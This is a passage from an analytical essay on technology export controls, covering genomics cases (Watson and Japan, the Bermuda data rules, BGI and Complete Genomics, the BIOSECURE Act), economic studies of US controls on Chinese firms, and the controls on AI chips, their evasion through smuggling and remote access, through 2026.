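James Watson, who discovered the structure of DNA with Francis Crick, joined the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in 1988 to run its genome research. That research became part of the Human Genome Project, an international effort that sequenced human DNA between 1990 and 2003. Watson told the Academy of Achievement that the project's planners expected it to take 15 years and cost $3 billion, or about a dollar a letter.

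Japan began work on automated sequencing in 1981, in a government project led by the biophysicist Akiyoshi Wada. American supporters of the genome project told Congress that this gave Japan a five-year lead, a claim that helped them win money for their own work. The Japanese machines were much less impressive than the claim suggested. At the speeds below, reading three billion letters just once would have taken far too long.

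| Stage of the Japanese project | Letters per day | Time to read three billion letters |
|---|---|---|
| Wada's goal | 1,000,000 | about 8 years |
| Revised goal, 1988 | 100,000 | about 82 years |
| Achieved by 1989 | about 10,000 | about 820 years |
| Potential output reported in June 1991 | 108,000 | about 76 years |

Watson complained that Japan paid too little. In 1990 Japan spent an estimated $5 million to $7 million on genome research, less than a tenth of what the US government spent. At a meeting in Moscow in June 1989, Watson took the only Japanese representative aside and told him his government should pay more or there would be problems. He hinted that the United States might make it hard for Japan to use databases and obtain research materials, and that Japan would have no part in planning the project.

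Watson followed this with *Letter from James D. Watson to Kenichi Matsubara* (1989), dated 14 July, to the biologist who had drafted the Japanese education ministry's genome programme. He refused an invitation to Japan and urged the country to support the Human Genome Organisation, a new international body, and to spend more on basic science. When a reporter for *Science* learned of the letter that autumn, Watson said that "if there is going to be war, I will fight it".

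Matsubara objected that the US government had set up a programme alone and then expected everyone else to follow its rules. Many Japanese scientists agreed that their government spent too little on basic research, but they resented the public humiliation. Some Americans were angry too. In a letter to the head of the Human Genome Organisation, the geneticist Larry Shapiro (1989) called Watson's remarks "arrogant and offensive" and said that other countries' research money need not serve Watson's personal vision of the project.

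The United States never carried out the threat. Watson came to regret the letter, and when he and Matsubara shared a stage in June 1991, nobody mentioned restricting access. By then Japan had increased its genome spending. Its 1991 budget, excluding agriculture, was about $15 million, compared with $160 million in the United States.

Watson's pressure may have contributed to the increase, but it did not start the Japanese programme. Cook-Deegan's *Chronology* dates the education ministry's programme to April 1989, two months before the Moscow meeting. Michio Oishi, a biologist at Tokyo University, thought that Watson had made officials take notice, and Japanese scientists had sought foreign pressure before to get money from their finance ministry. The largest increase went to the Science and Technology Agency, whose genome budget rose from about ¥200 million in 1990 to ¥1.2 billion in 1991.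 But that money paid to extend earlier pilot projects, and the finance ministry still cut what the education ministry's scientists had asked for.

The threat would also have been hard to carry out. The main public DNA databases, in the United States, Germany and Japan, exchanged their contents, so Japan had its own copy of the data American scientists had made public. Watson's office could more easily have held back unpublished results and laboratory materials, but even that would have been awkward for a project that depended on laboratories in several countries.

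### The Bermuda rules of 1996

In February 1996 the project's leaders met in Bermuda and agreed to the opposite policy. Laboratories would put new human DNA sequences into public databases every day, free to anyone, including countries that had paid nothing. The NIH and the US Department of Energy had previously allowed laboratories six months to release their data. The UC Santa Cruz Genomics Institute's *The broken promise that undermines human genome research* quotes the genome researcher David Haussler as saying that scientists outside the project usually kept their data for as long as they could.

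*The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces daily data sharing to biologists who studied the worm *C. elegans*. Two of them, John Sulston and Robert Waterston, had found that it helped laboratories catch errors and coordinate their work, and they proposed it for human DNA. Supporters also worried that gene patents would hold back research. Companies were also sequencing DNA and restricting access to their results.

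The daily release rule opened the data to all users, but pressure had a lot to do with its adoption. The NIH and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, together paid for 90 per cent of the project's human sequencing. Germany, France and Japan had existing or planned policies that conflicted with daily release, and they had to make exceptions to stay in the project.

Japan was slow to comply. In March 1998 the heads of the American and British programmes wrote to Matsubara again, in a letter that the National Human Genome Research Institute (2012) released under freedom of information law. They complained that only one of four Japanese groups was releasing unfinished sequences quickly, and that a government agency was holding finished sequences for review, sometimes for many months. If this continued, they wrote, the consequences for international cooperation "might well be significant". Watson's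 successors were now pressing Japan to share its data, after he had threatened in 1989 to withhold American data from it.

China was one of the six countries in the project, so its scientists both contributed to the public data and used them. They could download a new American sequence about a day after the laboratory produced it. No controls delayed their access, and there was almost no gap between the two countries in this part of genomics.

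### How China acquired sequencing technology

Building a sequencer required knowledge that the public genome data did not contain. BGI, a Chinese company formerly called the Beijing Genomics Institute, had taken part in the Human Genome Project and grew by sequencing DNA for customers around the world. It mainly used other companies' machines, especially those of the American manufacturer Illumina. In 2012 BGI offered to buy Complete Genomics, a Californian company with its own sequencing technology. Fierce Biotech's *BGI clears hurdle in buyout of Complete Genomics* noted that the purchase could make BGI less dependent on its suppliers.

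The price was about $117.6 million, or $3.15 a share. Illumina made a rival bid of $123.5 million. According to GEN, a biotechnology magazine, Complete Genomics turned down the higher offer because it thought American antitrust officials would probably block a merger between the two competitors.

Illumina objected to the sale of Complete Genomics to BGI, and some scientists and politicians called the deal a threat to American competitiveness. Illumina stood to lose both a company it wanted to buy and some of its sales to BGI, a major customer. BioCentury's *U.S. committee clears Complete Genomics, BGI deal* reported that the head of Complete Genomics, who wanted the deal to go through, told employees that it "raises no national security concerns". *BGI cleared to acquire Complete Genomics* (2012), on the physics and genomics blog Infoproc, called the security argument "highly implausible"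 because sequencing was advancing quickly and had many competing technologies.

The government committee that screens foreign takeovers for security risks cleared the purchase in December 2012. The Federal Trade Commission ended its antitrust investigation on 4 January 2013, informing BGI's lawyers in *Proposed Acquisition of Complete Genomics, Inc. by Wang Jian (BGI-Shenzhen)* (2013) that no further action was warranted.

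BGI's affiliate MGI then developed the American technology into its own line of sequencers and began competing with Illumina. American officials let a Chinese company buy an American company whose technology the buyer lacked in 2012, though they had objected when a Japanese company tried to buy Fairchild in 1987.

A refusal would probably have delayed China's first competitive sequencer, because BGI would have had to find another company to buy or develop a design from scratch. The length of the delay is much harder to estimate. If Infoproc was right about the number of competing technologies, BGI might have found a substitute within a year or two. But buying a whole company also brought engineers who understood its machines, and the Bucy Report had considered expertise like theirs more valuable than the machines.

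### Chinese restrictions on samples and data

China's own controls on genomics predate most of the American ones. They cover human genetic material and the data derived from it. Foreign organisations generally need a Chinese partner to work with samples from China, and the partners need official approval for many joint projects and for sending samples abroad.

These rules can delay or stop a foreign study, and a drug company that wants to test a treatment in China may have to allow for them in its plans. They give China less control over genetics as a whole, because foreign scientists can often study people of Chinese descent elsewhere. No study appears to measure how much research the rules have delayed, and the number of refused applications would be a poor guide to the delay, as it was to the effects of CoCom.

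### American restrictions and the BIOSECURE Act

The American government later became much more worried about BGI and put several of the group's units on the Entity List. It also began to require licences to export some advanced laboratory instruments used to analyse cells and proteins, and it restricted transfers of large sets of Americans' genetic data to China. The data restriction differs from an ordinary technology control because its main purpose is to keep information about Americans from a foreign government.

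The BIOSECURE Act, which became law on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual defence act, restricts what Americans buy from China. It bars federal agencies from making or renewing a contract with a company that uses equipment or services from a "biotechnology company of concern" to carry out the contract, according to Baker McKenzie's *The BIOSECURE Act becomes law* (2026). The act also restricts federal grants, so a laboratory that wants government money may have to give up its Chinese sequencers, even though it can still buy them legally.

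Earlier drafts of the BIOSECURE Act named five Chinese firms, including BGI and MGI. Sidley's *BIOSECURE Act Included in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) explains that the final version covers biotechnology companies on a Defense Department list of "Chinese military companies" and lets officials add others that meet certain criteria. In *The final BIOSECURE Act*, the analyst Dirk van der Kley counts 16 Chinese firms at immediate risk of being cut off from American biotechnology.

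The act will take effect slowly. The White House budget office had a year from enactment to publish its first list of companies, so the list was due by 18 December 2026. Tiber Creek Group's *Fiscal Year 2026 NDAA* (2025) sets out the remaining steps. If officials use all the time allowed for each, the dates are:

Guidance on the list: 18 December 2026 + 180 days = 16 June 2027

New purchasing rules: 16 June 2027 + 1 year = 16 June 2028

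Ban on firms from the military list: 16 June 2028 + 60 days = 15 August 2028

Some customers will probably switch suppliers before then. Van der Kley argues that the act's power comes from high American drug prices, which make the US market too valuable for companies to lose, and notes that President Trump is trying to lower them.

If the act works, Chinese firms will earn less in the United States and have less to spend on research. American officials made the same argument about Japanese memory chips in the 1980s. But the act does not stop MGI from making sequencers or selling them in China and elsewhere, so any delay would be indirect.

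BGI has responded by presenting itself as a defender of openness. In February 2026 its chairman, Wang Jian, attended a meeting in Bermuda for the thirtieth anniversary of the data rules, where the company says he argued for open science and international cooperation (BGI Group, 2026). BGI helped produce the genome project's public data, but it also has a commercial interest in open markets.

### China's ban on Illumina's machines

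In February 2025 China added Illumina to its "unreliable entity list", which lets the government restrict a foreign company's business there. Liao's *China Adds US Gene Sequencing Giant Illumina to Unreliable Entity List* reports that the commerce ministry accused Illumina of cutting ties with Chinese firms and discriminating against them. The announcement came shortly after the United States imposed a 10 per cent tariff on Chinese goods.

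On 4 March, after Washington had doubled that tariff, China banned imports of Illumina's sequencers. It lifted the ban on 10 November, following a trade truce. Global Trade Alert's *China* (2025) reports that the announcement lifting the ban also removed ten other American companies from the list. Illumina (2025) said that it was still on the list and that Chinese customers still needed government approval to buy its instruments.

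The timing suggests that the ban was mainly leverage in the tariff dispute. It hurt Illumina, whose total revenue stalled for two quarters as its Chinese sales fell (Fierce Biotech's *Illumina shares rise as China set to lift sequencer export ban*). It also partly protected MGI from its main American competitor, much as Napoleon's blockade had protected French cotton spinners. The ban's eight months gave MGI little time to build factories or design a new machine, but the approval requirement may protect it for longer.

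### The evidence on delay

No study appears to estimate how long American restrictions have delayed Chinese genomics. The price of sequencing a genome has fallen everywhere as the machines have improved, so a lower price in China does not show that the controls failed. A better test would compare what laboratories in China and in an unrestricted country paid for similar work before and after each restriction, although competition from MGI could still lower prices in both places.

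Market shares are also hard to interpret. If Illumina loses customers in China, the cause could be MGI's prices, Chinese government policy or fear that Washington will cut off supplies. Illumina's losses in 2025 are almost no evidence of the effect of American controls, because Beijing blocked the sales.

The ban still suggests that China did not depend heavily on American sequencers, since a government that expected serious harm to its own laboratories would have been less likely to turn away new Illumina machines for eight months. China may have accepted some harm to put pressure on Washington, and laboratories could keep using their existing machines. Even so, the contrast with lithography is clear, since Chinese chipmakers still buy ASML's machines whenever they can. By 2025 an American embargo on new sequencers would probably have delayed China only briefly, partly because the United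 States had allowed the sale of Complete Genomics twelve years earlier.

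## Controls on Chinese firms and the statistical studies of their effects, 2007 to 2022

Economists have measured the effect of American controls on Chinese manufacturers much more precisely than anyone has measured the effect on Chinese genomics. Their best opportunity came from a 2007 rule on goods with military uses, because officials proposed a long list of products and then dropped some of them.

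### The 2007 rule on military uses

The rule applied to products that American companies could otherwise send to China without a licence, including certain lasers, composite materials, aircraft engines and navigation systems. From June 2007 an exporter needed a licence if it knew that the product was intended for military use. It could still sell the same products to civilian customers without one.

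BIS's *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls* (2007) followed a draft published the year before, which drew more than 1,000 pages of comments. Many exporters argued that China could buy the listed products elsewhere or already made them. BIS reviewed the list again and cut it from 47 classification numbers to 31. It gave most weight to military usefulness but also considered foreign supply and the size of American sales. BIS also closed a loophole that would have let companies escape the rule by adding cryptography, because the draft restricted some products but exempted similar ones with stronger encryption.

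Other complaints remained. Some European governments had already said they would not adopt similar controls. Exporters that sold through distributors often did not know where their products ended up but risked penalties if they should have known. Chinese firms could apply for advance approval as "validated end-users", but most could not meet the requirements.

In April 2020 BIS extended the rule to listed products going to military organisations, whatever the intended use, according to a notice reproduced in Visual Compliance's *Expansion of Export, Reexport, and Transfer (in-Country) Controls for Military End Use*.

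### How Chinese importers responded

*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese firms that lost easy access to controlled products with firms that nearly did. Under the classification used in trade statistics, which differs from the one in export rules, the draft covered 77 types of physical product, and BIS dropped 18 of them. The affected firms had imported at least one of the other 59 before 2007, while the comparison firms had imported only products that BIS dropped.

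The study followed about 10,000 firms between 2000 and 2013 and estimated the effect of the rule by subtraction:

effect = change at importers of restricted products − change at importers of dropped products only

This removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as China's rapid growth. It works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule.

| Outcome | Share of firms with any, before 2007 | Effect on that share (percentage points) | Effect on the amount |
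|---|---|---|---|
| Imports of restricted goods from the United States | 27% | −18.2 | −89.5% |
| Imports of restricted goods from all countries | 53% | −10.1 | −55.4% |
| R&D spending | 32% | +3.6 | +49.1% |
| Patent applications | 12% | +2.8 | +41.3% |
| Patent applications related to restricted goods | 2% | +1.1 | +65.1% |
| Active inventors | 14% | +2.3 | +30.4% |

The drop in imports is surprisingly large for a rule that did not restrict civilian sales. Many American exporters could not tell which Chinese customers had military ties, so they avoided any sale that might get them into trouble. Suppliers in other countries did not replace the lost American sales.

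The 89.5 per cent figure is an average across firms that counts small and large buyers equally, so it does not mean that trade in these goods fell by nine-tenths. The choice of groups may also exaggerate the fall. The comparison firms had bought none of the restricted goods before 2007, so their purchases could not fall, while some of the affected firms would have stopped buying anyway.

The patent figure needs similar care. Most firms had no patents, and a logarithm cannot handle zeros, so Liu and colleagues used a related function called the inverse hyperbolic sine. The average firm scored 0.24 on this scale before 2007, and the rule added 0.096. Converting back gives:

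sinh(0.24 + 0.096) ÷ sinh(0.24) − 1 ≈ 0.41, or 41 per cent

On this scale, which plays down the heaviest patenters, the increase amounts to roughly one extra application a year for every ten firms.

The evidence that innovation rose is fairly good. R&D and patenting moved in parallel in the two groups until 2007 and then diverged. Patents that the Chinese authorities later granted also increased, so firms were probably not just filing copies of foreign inventions. When Liu and colleagues matched each affected firm with a very similar one, the rise in patents remained, but the rise in R&D spending was no longer statistically significant. Another method, which used far fewer firms, produced estimates that were similar in size but much less certain.

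A remaining worry is that the products BIS kept in the rule were those with the most military value. If the Chinese government was spending more on those fields, innovation would have risen there even without the rule. Private firms accounted for most of the response, which makes a state defence programme a less likely explanation, though private firms can receive state money too.

Liu and colleagues also studied Chinese companies that made the restricted goods and sold them to affected firms. These suppliers' patent applications in the restricted technologies rose by 361 per cent, again from a very low base, while their other patenting barely changed. This looks like a deliberate effort to replace American products. However, the figure may be too high, because the tax records that identify the suppliers begin in 2014, seven years after the rule, and a company that had developed a good substitute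 by then was more likely to appear in them as a supplier.

### Why patents are not the same as capability

A patent application describes an idea that the applicant considers new. It does not show that the idea works well, that a factory can produce it at a reasonable cost, or that it matches the import it is meant to replace. R&D spending is an even less direct measure of capability, since it doesn't measure what the research produced.

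Much of the extra patenting was also in fields unrelated to the restricted goods. A firm that could not buy a particular laser might sensibly have redesigned its product to work without one or moved into another business, neither of which would give China the laser.

Liu and colleagues leave open whether the patents led to lasting improvements in technology or productivity. Their results make it plausible that the 2007 rule sped up some Chinese innovation, but they do not show when China could make any of the 59 products, so they cannot be used to estimate any delay the rule caused.

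### ZTE, Huawei and SMIC

The 2007 rule required exporters to work out what a buyer intended. The Entity List is easier to apply because exporters only have to check the buyer's name. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) report in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* that BIS never listed more than 25 Chinese firms a year before 2018. It has averaged 140 a year since, with 308 in 2024.

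The Commerce Department used a separate kind of order to bar American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, after ZTE broke a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. Because ZTE depended on American chips, the ban soon forced it to halt most of its business. The Trump administration lifted the ban after ZTE agreed to pay a fine and replace its management.

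Huawei was a much bigger target. It had become the world's largest maker of telecommunications equipment in 2012, and by 2020 it was the largest maker of smartphones too. In January 2019 the US Justice Department accused it of evading sanctions on Iran and stealing trade secrets, and in May BIS put it on the Entity List, according to Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Technological Leadership?*

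The listing restricted Huawei's American suppliers, but the company designed its own phone chips and had them made in Taiwan. In 2020 the United States blocked that production by extending the foreign direct product rule to those chips. Lind and Mastanduno collect several verdicts on the new restrictions, including CNN's, which called them a "lethal blow".

Huawei lost much of its smartphone business, but it recovered. By September 2023, about three years after the "lethal blow", it had a new phone that, according to *Forbes*, might force the US government to change its policy. In March 2024 the *Guardian* reported that the company was growing at its fastest rate in four years. Lind and Mastanduno consider it arguably stronger than before, partly because it had to develop its own operating system and can now challenge Google and Apple in software.

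Gina Raimondo, the American Commerce Secretary, took a different view of the phone. In April 2024 she played down its chip and said that Chinese technology was "years behind what we have in the United States". Both views may be right, since a company can rebuild its sales with chips that are worse than its foreign competitors'. Huawei's fast growth after a slump also does not mean that it had regained its former size.

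BIS listed SMIC because of its ties to the Chinese military. The agency generally refused licences for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometres or below. This wording left a large gap, because much of the equipment used to make 7-nanometre chips can also make older ones and so is not uniquely required. SMIC later produced 7-nanometre chips.

A listing did not cut a firm off completely either. The congressman Michael McCaul found that the US government had approved more than $100 billion of licences for exports to Huawei and SMIC between November 2020 and April 2021, according to Tom's Hardware's *US-China tech export approval rate proof of policy failure says ex-Pentagon analyst*. A licensed sale may never take place, so actual trade may have been much smaller.

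In October 2022 BIS restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China as a whole, rather than only to named firms. *Export Controls Beyond Security*, a Scowcroft issue brief, describes this as a change from firm-level restrictions to "ecosystem-wide denial".

### What happened to firms on the Entity List

Albertson and colleagues compared the accounts of Chinese firms that BIS had listed with those of firms it had not listed, or had not yet listed. From this comparison they estimated that listing reduced a firm's revenue by an average of 58 per cent, its cash by 51 per cent, its total assets by 36 per cent and its workforce by 33 per cent.

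Revenue was down by 35 per cent after one year on the list and 82 per cent after five, although only firms listed before 2020 had been on it that long. Electronics and computer firms lost revenue fastest.

Albertson and colleagues suggest that restrictions on what listed firms could buy may have reduced their sales because the firms made worse products without American parts, failed to fill their orders, or lost customers who thought them risky. If customers left because of the risk, the lost revenue is only weak evidence that a firm's technology suffered.

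The study found no significant effect on profit or on solvency ratios, which indicate whether a firm can pay its debts. It concludes that listing makes firms smaller but does not, on average, force them out of business. The evidence on survival is weak because the sample includes only firms with at least three years of accounts after their listing, which excludes any that collapsed sooner. Only 149 of the 1,227 listed firms had enough data.

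The revenue figure may overstate the loss of business. If the owners of a listed firm moved its contracts to a new, unlisted company, the study could not detect it, and the firm would seem to shrink while the business continued under another name. The average firm in the sample also had only about 640 employees, so the results may not apply to a giant like Huawei, which had far more money to spend on replacements.

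### How a firm can shrink and innovate more

The two studies examined different restrictions, which may explain why one found these losses and the other found a rise in innovation after 2007. The 2007 rule affected particular products, and importers could still buy most other American goods, whereas a firm on the Entity List may lose access to almost everything American.

The same restriction could reduce a firm's sales and lead it to innovate more. Without an American component, the firm sells less at first, and it may then spend more on developing a replacement. Liu and colleagues found signs of both effects. Affected firms' sales fell by 3.4 per cent and their capital by 5.7 per cent, while their patenting rose. Albertson and colleagues cite several other studies that found more R&D or patenting among firms on the Entity List itself.

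Suppose a firm has sales of 100 million yuan and spends 4 million on R&D. If its sales fall by 58 per cent and its R&D spending rises by half, R&D goes from 4 per cent of sales to

6 ÷ 42 = 14 per cent.

The example combines figures from two different groups of firms, but it shows the difficulty. A firm with plenty of cash or generous government support can continue this way for years, but another may run out of money before its replacement is ready.

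Timing also matters for delay, because sales begin to fall within a year, while a new component may take many years to develop, if it ever works. A study that ended after three years would therefore miss any later gain.

### Losses to American suppliers

American companies also paid for the controls. Crosignani and colleagues looked at what happened to US suppliers when BIS put one of their Chinese customers on a restricted list. In the following 20 trading days, the suppliers' shares fell by an average of 2.5 per cent more than movements in the wider market would explain. This cost the average supplier $857 million in market value:

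$857 million × 156 suppliers ≈ $134 billion

The paper puts the total fall in the companies' market value at $130 billion. This reflects investors' lower valuations rather than money the companies lost, but their accounts also show damage. Suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6 per cent and their employment by 6.6 per cent compared with similar firms. They did not significantly cut investment, but banks charged them more for loans.

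Suppliers also dropped Chinese customers that were not on any list, probably because they feared that those customers would resell to listed firms or be listed next. Three years later, the suppliers had not made up for the lost business with new customers at home or in allied countries. Exporters had reacted to the 2007 rule with similar caution.

Their former customers, the listed Chinese firms, did better. They found new domestic suppliers, and the total number of companies supplying them hardly changed. Revenue rose at non-American companies that already sold to them, as it did for a time at ASML. But the replacements were probably not as good as the American originals, which would help explain why the listed firms lost so much revenue.

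CSIS's *Do Export Controls Erode the United States' Lead* replies to Marco Macchiavelli, one of Crosignani's co-authors. It accepts that controls cost American companies sales, but argues that their position relative to foreign competitors matters more, and that effective controls must also stop non-American suppliers. This is a fair point about the purpose of controls, but the results of Crosignani's study suggest that many of the listings did not meet that condition, since foreign suppliers were gaining sales.

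The cost has probably grown, because controls now affect more trade. According to *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a 2026 working paper from the US Census Bureau, the share of American exports subject to controls doubled between 2010 and 2024.

### China's limits on rare earths in 2010

China has imposed export controls of its own, on rare earths, and foreign companies responded by innovating, as French cotton spinners had during Napoleon's blockade. Rare earths are 17 metals that manufacturers use in small amounts in magnets, batteries, catalysts and many other products. In 2009 China mined 98 per cent of the world's supply.

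In July 2010 China cut its export quota for rare earths for the rest of the year by 72 per cent. In September it reportedly halted rare-earth shipments to Japan after Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat. Prices outside China rose to between 10 and 45 times their earlier level. The United States, Japan, the European Union and Canada challenged the restrictions at the World Trade Organization and won in 2014, and China removed the quotas the following year.

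*Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025) compares industries that depended heavily on rare earths with those that did not. It gives more weight to metals that are hard to replace, and uses a language model to identify patents for using rare earths more efficiently or avoiding them. For example, the Korean firm Daesung Electric patented a position sensor redesigned to work without a rare-earth magnet, and gave the recent price rise as a reason.

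Outside China, an industry one standard deviation more exposed than average had 7.4 per cent more of these patents after 2010, and its exports grew 0.35 percentage points a year faster. Exposed industries inside China, which could still get rare earths easily, showed neither effect. These are comparisons between industries, so they do not prove that the restrictions made foreign manufacturers better off overall. In Alfaro and colleagues' economic model, innovation offset almost all of the loss to other countries.

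The export and productivity figures make this better evidence of capability than patents alone would be. Exposed industries outside China became more productive relative to others, so at least some of the inventions seem to have been useful.

China's 2010 export limits led customers to use smaller amounts of rare earths, but foreign companies had much less success in producing their own. The main American mine reopened, soon closed when its owner went bankrupt, and did not restart until 2018. China still does about 90 per cent of the processing, and in April 2025 it restricted exports again.

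This also limits how far the result applies to American controls on China. A carmaker can design a motor with a smaller magnet or none, but a chipmaker that needs an EUV machine cannot make do with part of one. It has to either build the machine or find another way to print the chip.

### The lack of a count across many cases

No dataset appears to record how often technology controls have succeeded across many countries and periods. The best-known collections, such as the Global Sanctions Data Base, cover economic sanctions in general. Governments usually impose sanctions to punish another country or change its behaviour, so the success rate of sanctions would be weak evidence of whether technology controls delayed a rival in getting a technology.

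Goswami's review of controls on nuclear, space, defence and computing technology comes closest to providing a success rate, but does not give one. He would judge each control by the aims of the government that imposed it, including unstated ones. This makes successes hard to count, because two researchers could disagree about what a government wanted. An official could also claim after a failure that the aim had been modest all along.

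Goswami suspects that such controls may mainly split the world's technology markets into separate blocs, without stopping rivals from advancing. The firm-level studies offer some support, because listed Chinese firms replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones. But the controls in these studies are recent, nearly all American and aimed at one unusually large and capable country. Firms in a smaller country might shrink as the listed Chinese firms did, but not produce the patents that those firms produced.

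## Controls on AI chips and how they were evaded, 2022 to 2026

In October 2022, BIS imposed controls on China as a whole that focused on computing power, because Chinese AI developers could read published research and hire good engineers but could not get the best chips at home.

### Why large AI models need so many chips

The AI model behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which computers adjust during training as they process text. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations for every parameter and every token, a token being a piece of text slightly shorter than a word. A hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would need

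6 × 10¹² × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁵ operations.

The H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia launched in 2022, can do about 989 trillion operations a second at a precision often used in training. In practice it might reach 400 trillion. At that rate, one H100 would take about 7,100 years to train the model, and 50,000 would take about 52 days.

Chips training a model must constantly exchange results, so slow links between them waste much of their speed. Answering one question with a finished model takes far less arithmetic than training it, but a popular service has to answer millions of people. Running a model also depends heavily on memory, because a chip has to read the model's parameters again and again as it generates each answer.

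A developer can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, though this costs more and uses more electricity. The American government worries that the resulting models could help with weapons of mass destruction and cyber-espionage, two of the dangers listed in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

### The first limits and the chips designed to fit under them

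BIS rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip works on. A chip can usually do twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so multiplying by the bit length gives about the same score either way. For the H100 and the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia later made for China, the calculation is:

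H100: 989 × 16 = 15,824

H20: 148 × 16 = 2,368

The October 2022 rule covered chips that had both a speed equivalent to a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and the ability to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its best chips that exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. They did the arithmetic for AI about as fast as the originals, and Nvidia could legally sell them to China.

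A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap by dropping the link-speed test. It also added limits on performance density, a chip's TPP divided by its area, so that buyers could not get the same power from many small chips. One new limit was a TPP of 2,400 for chips above a fairly low density. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP 32 points below that limit.

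| Nvidia chip | Trillions of 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Memory speed (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | about 2,000 |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 4,800 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | about 8,000 |

It takes almost seven H20s to match the arithmetic of one H100, so the H20 is a poor chip for training. But its memory is faster than the H100's, which makes it quite good at running models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had limited the features that mattered most for training but not memory speed, so Nvidia could give the chip fast memory. British officials had a similar problem in the 1820s and 1830s, when they judged machines by the thickness of a screw. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended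 the controls to the fast memory itself, which Chinese firms needed for their own chips.

### The country tiers of January 2025

A ban on sales to China does little if a company in a third country can buy the chips and pass them on. In its last days, the Biden administration tried to prevent this with worldwide licensing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, sorted countries into three tiers and introduced the first controls on the parameters of some advanced models.

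Close allies and partners faced few limits. The law firm Hogan Lovells lists Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan among them. For certain shipments, buyers in these countries had to promise not to pass the chips on, or rent them out over a network, to anyone outside the group. Most of the world, including friendly countries such as Poland and Switzerland, was in a middle tier, with caps on how much computing power each country could import. China and other countries under American arms embargoes remained the most restricted.

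Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Nvidia publicly attacked the rule as soon as the government announced it, and foreign governments also objected. That May, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement, which took eighteen months. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes confusion in the meantime over which parts of the old guidance still applied.

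### Licences in return for a share of revenue

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia privately that the H20 now needed a licence, which stopped sales to China. It reversed this decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15 per cent of the revenue from H20 sales in China. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

President Trump went much further in December 2025, when he announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200 if the government received 25 per cent. Within eight months, American policy had gone from blocking the H20 to allowing a chip with almost seven times its TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the change into law in January, replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Case-by-case review applies only to chips with a TPP below 21,000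 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 meets both conditions, while the B200, from the newer Blackwell generation, meets neither.

Exporters must also certify that there is enough supply for American customers and that sales to China will not delay American orders, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. These conditions protect American buyers, and the payments, a quarter of the price, benefit the Treasury, but neither makes a chip less useful to a Chinese developer, so they did not make the H200 any safer to sell. If it was already safe, the presumption of denial had lost Nvidia sales for no good reason.

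China has bought surprisingly few H200s. Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that about 40,000 had reached the mainland by November 2026.

### How much computing power China smuggled and rented

Chinese companies have also gained access to restricted chips through smugglers, who move them into China without a licence, and through remote access, where the chips stay in a data centre abroad and the customer uses them over a network.

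Remote access was generally legal until November 2026. A client alert from the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this to a 2009 BIS opinion that providing computing power over a network was not an export. BIS confirmed that view in 2014, when few people foresaw that renting a chip would be almost as good as owning one. Morales (2026) reports in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips through Norway* that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, used more than 2,000 B200s in a Norwegian data centre through a Singaporean subsidiary.

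Smuggling is harder to measure, since nobody involved wants to leave records. The largest recent estimate comes from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity had ended up in China. The firm compares the number of chips leaving factories with the number it can find in data centres outside China, and the first number has consistently been far larger.

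Trade statistics provide a partial check. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending. Much of this gap has an innocent explanation, because Taiwan records a product's first destination, while China records where it was made. A server shipped from Taiwan to China through Malaysia therefore counts as an import from Taiwan in China's figures, but not as an export to China in Taiwan's. The category also includes ordinary servers that need no licence. But the equipment reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia averages $350,000 to $450,000 a unit, far too much for ordinary servers. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in the 2026 figures.

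Legal sales can account for only a small part of that. At an assumed $40,000 each, the 40,000 licensed H200s would have been worth $1.6 billion.

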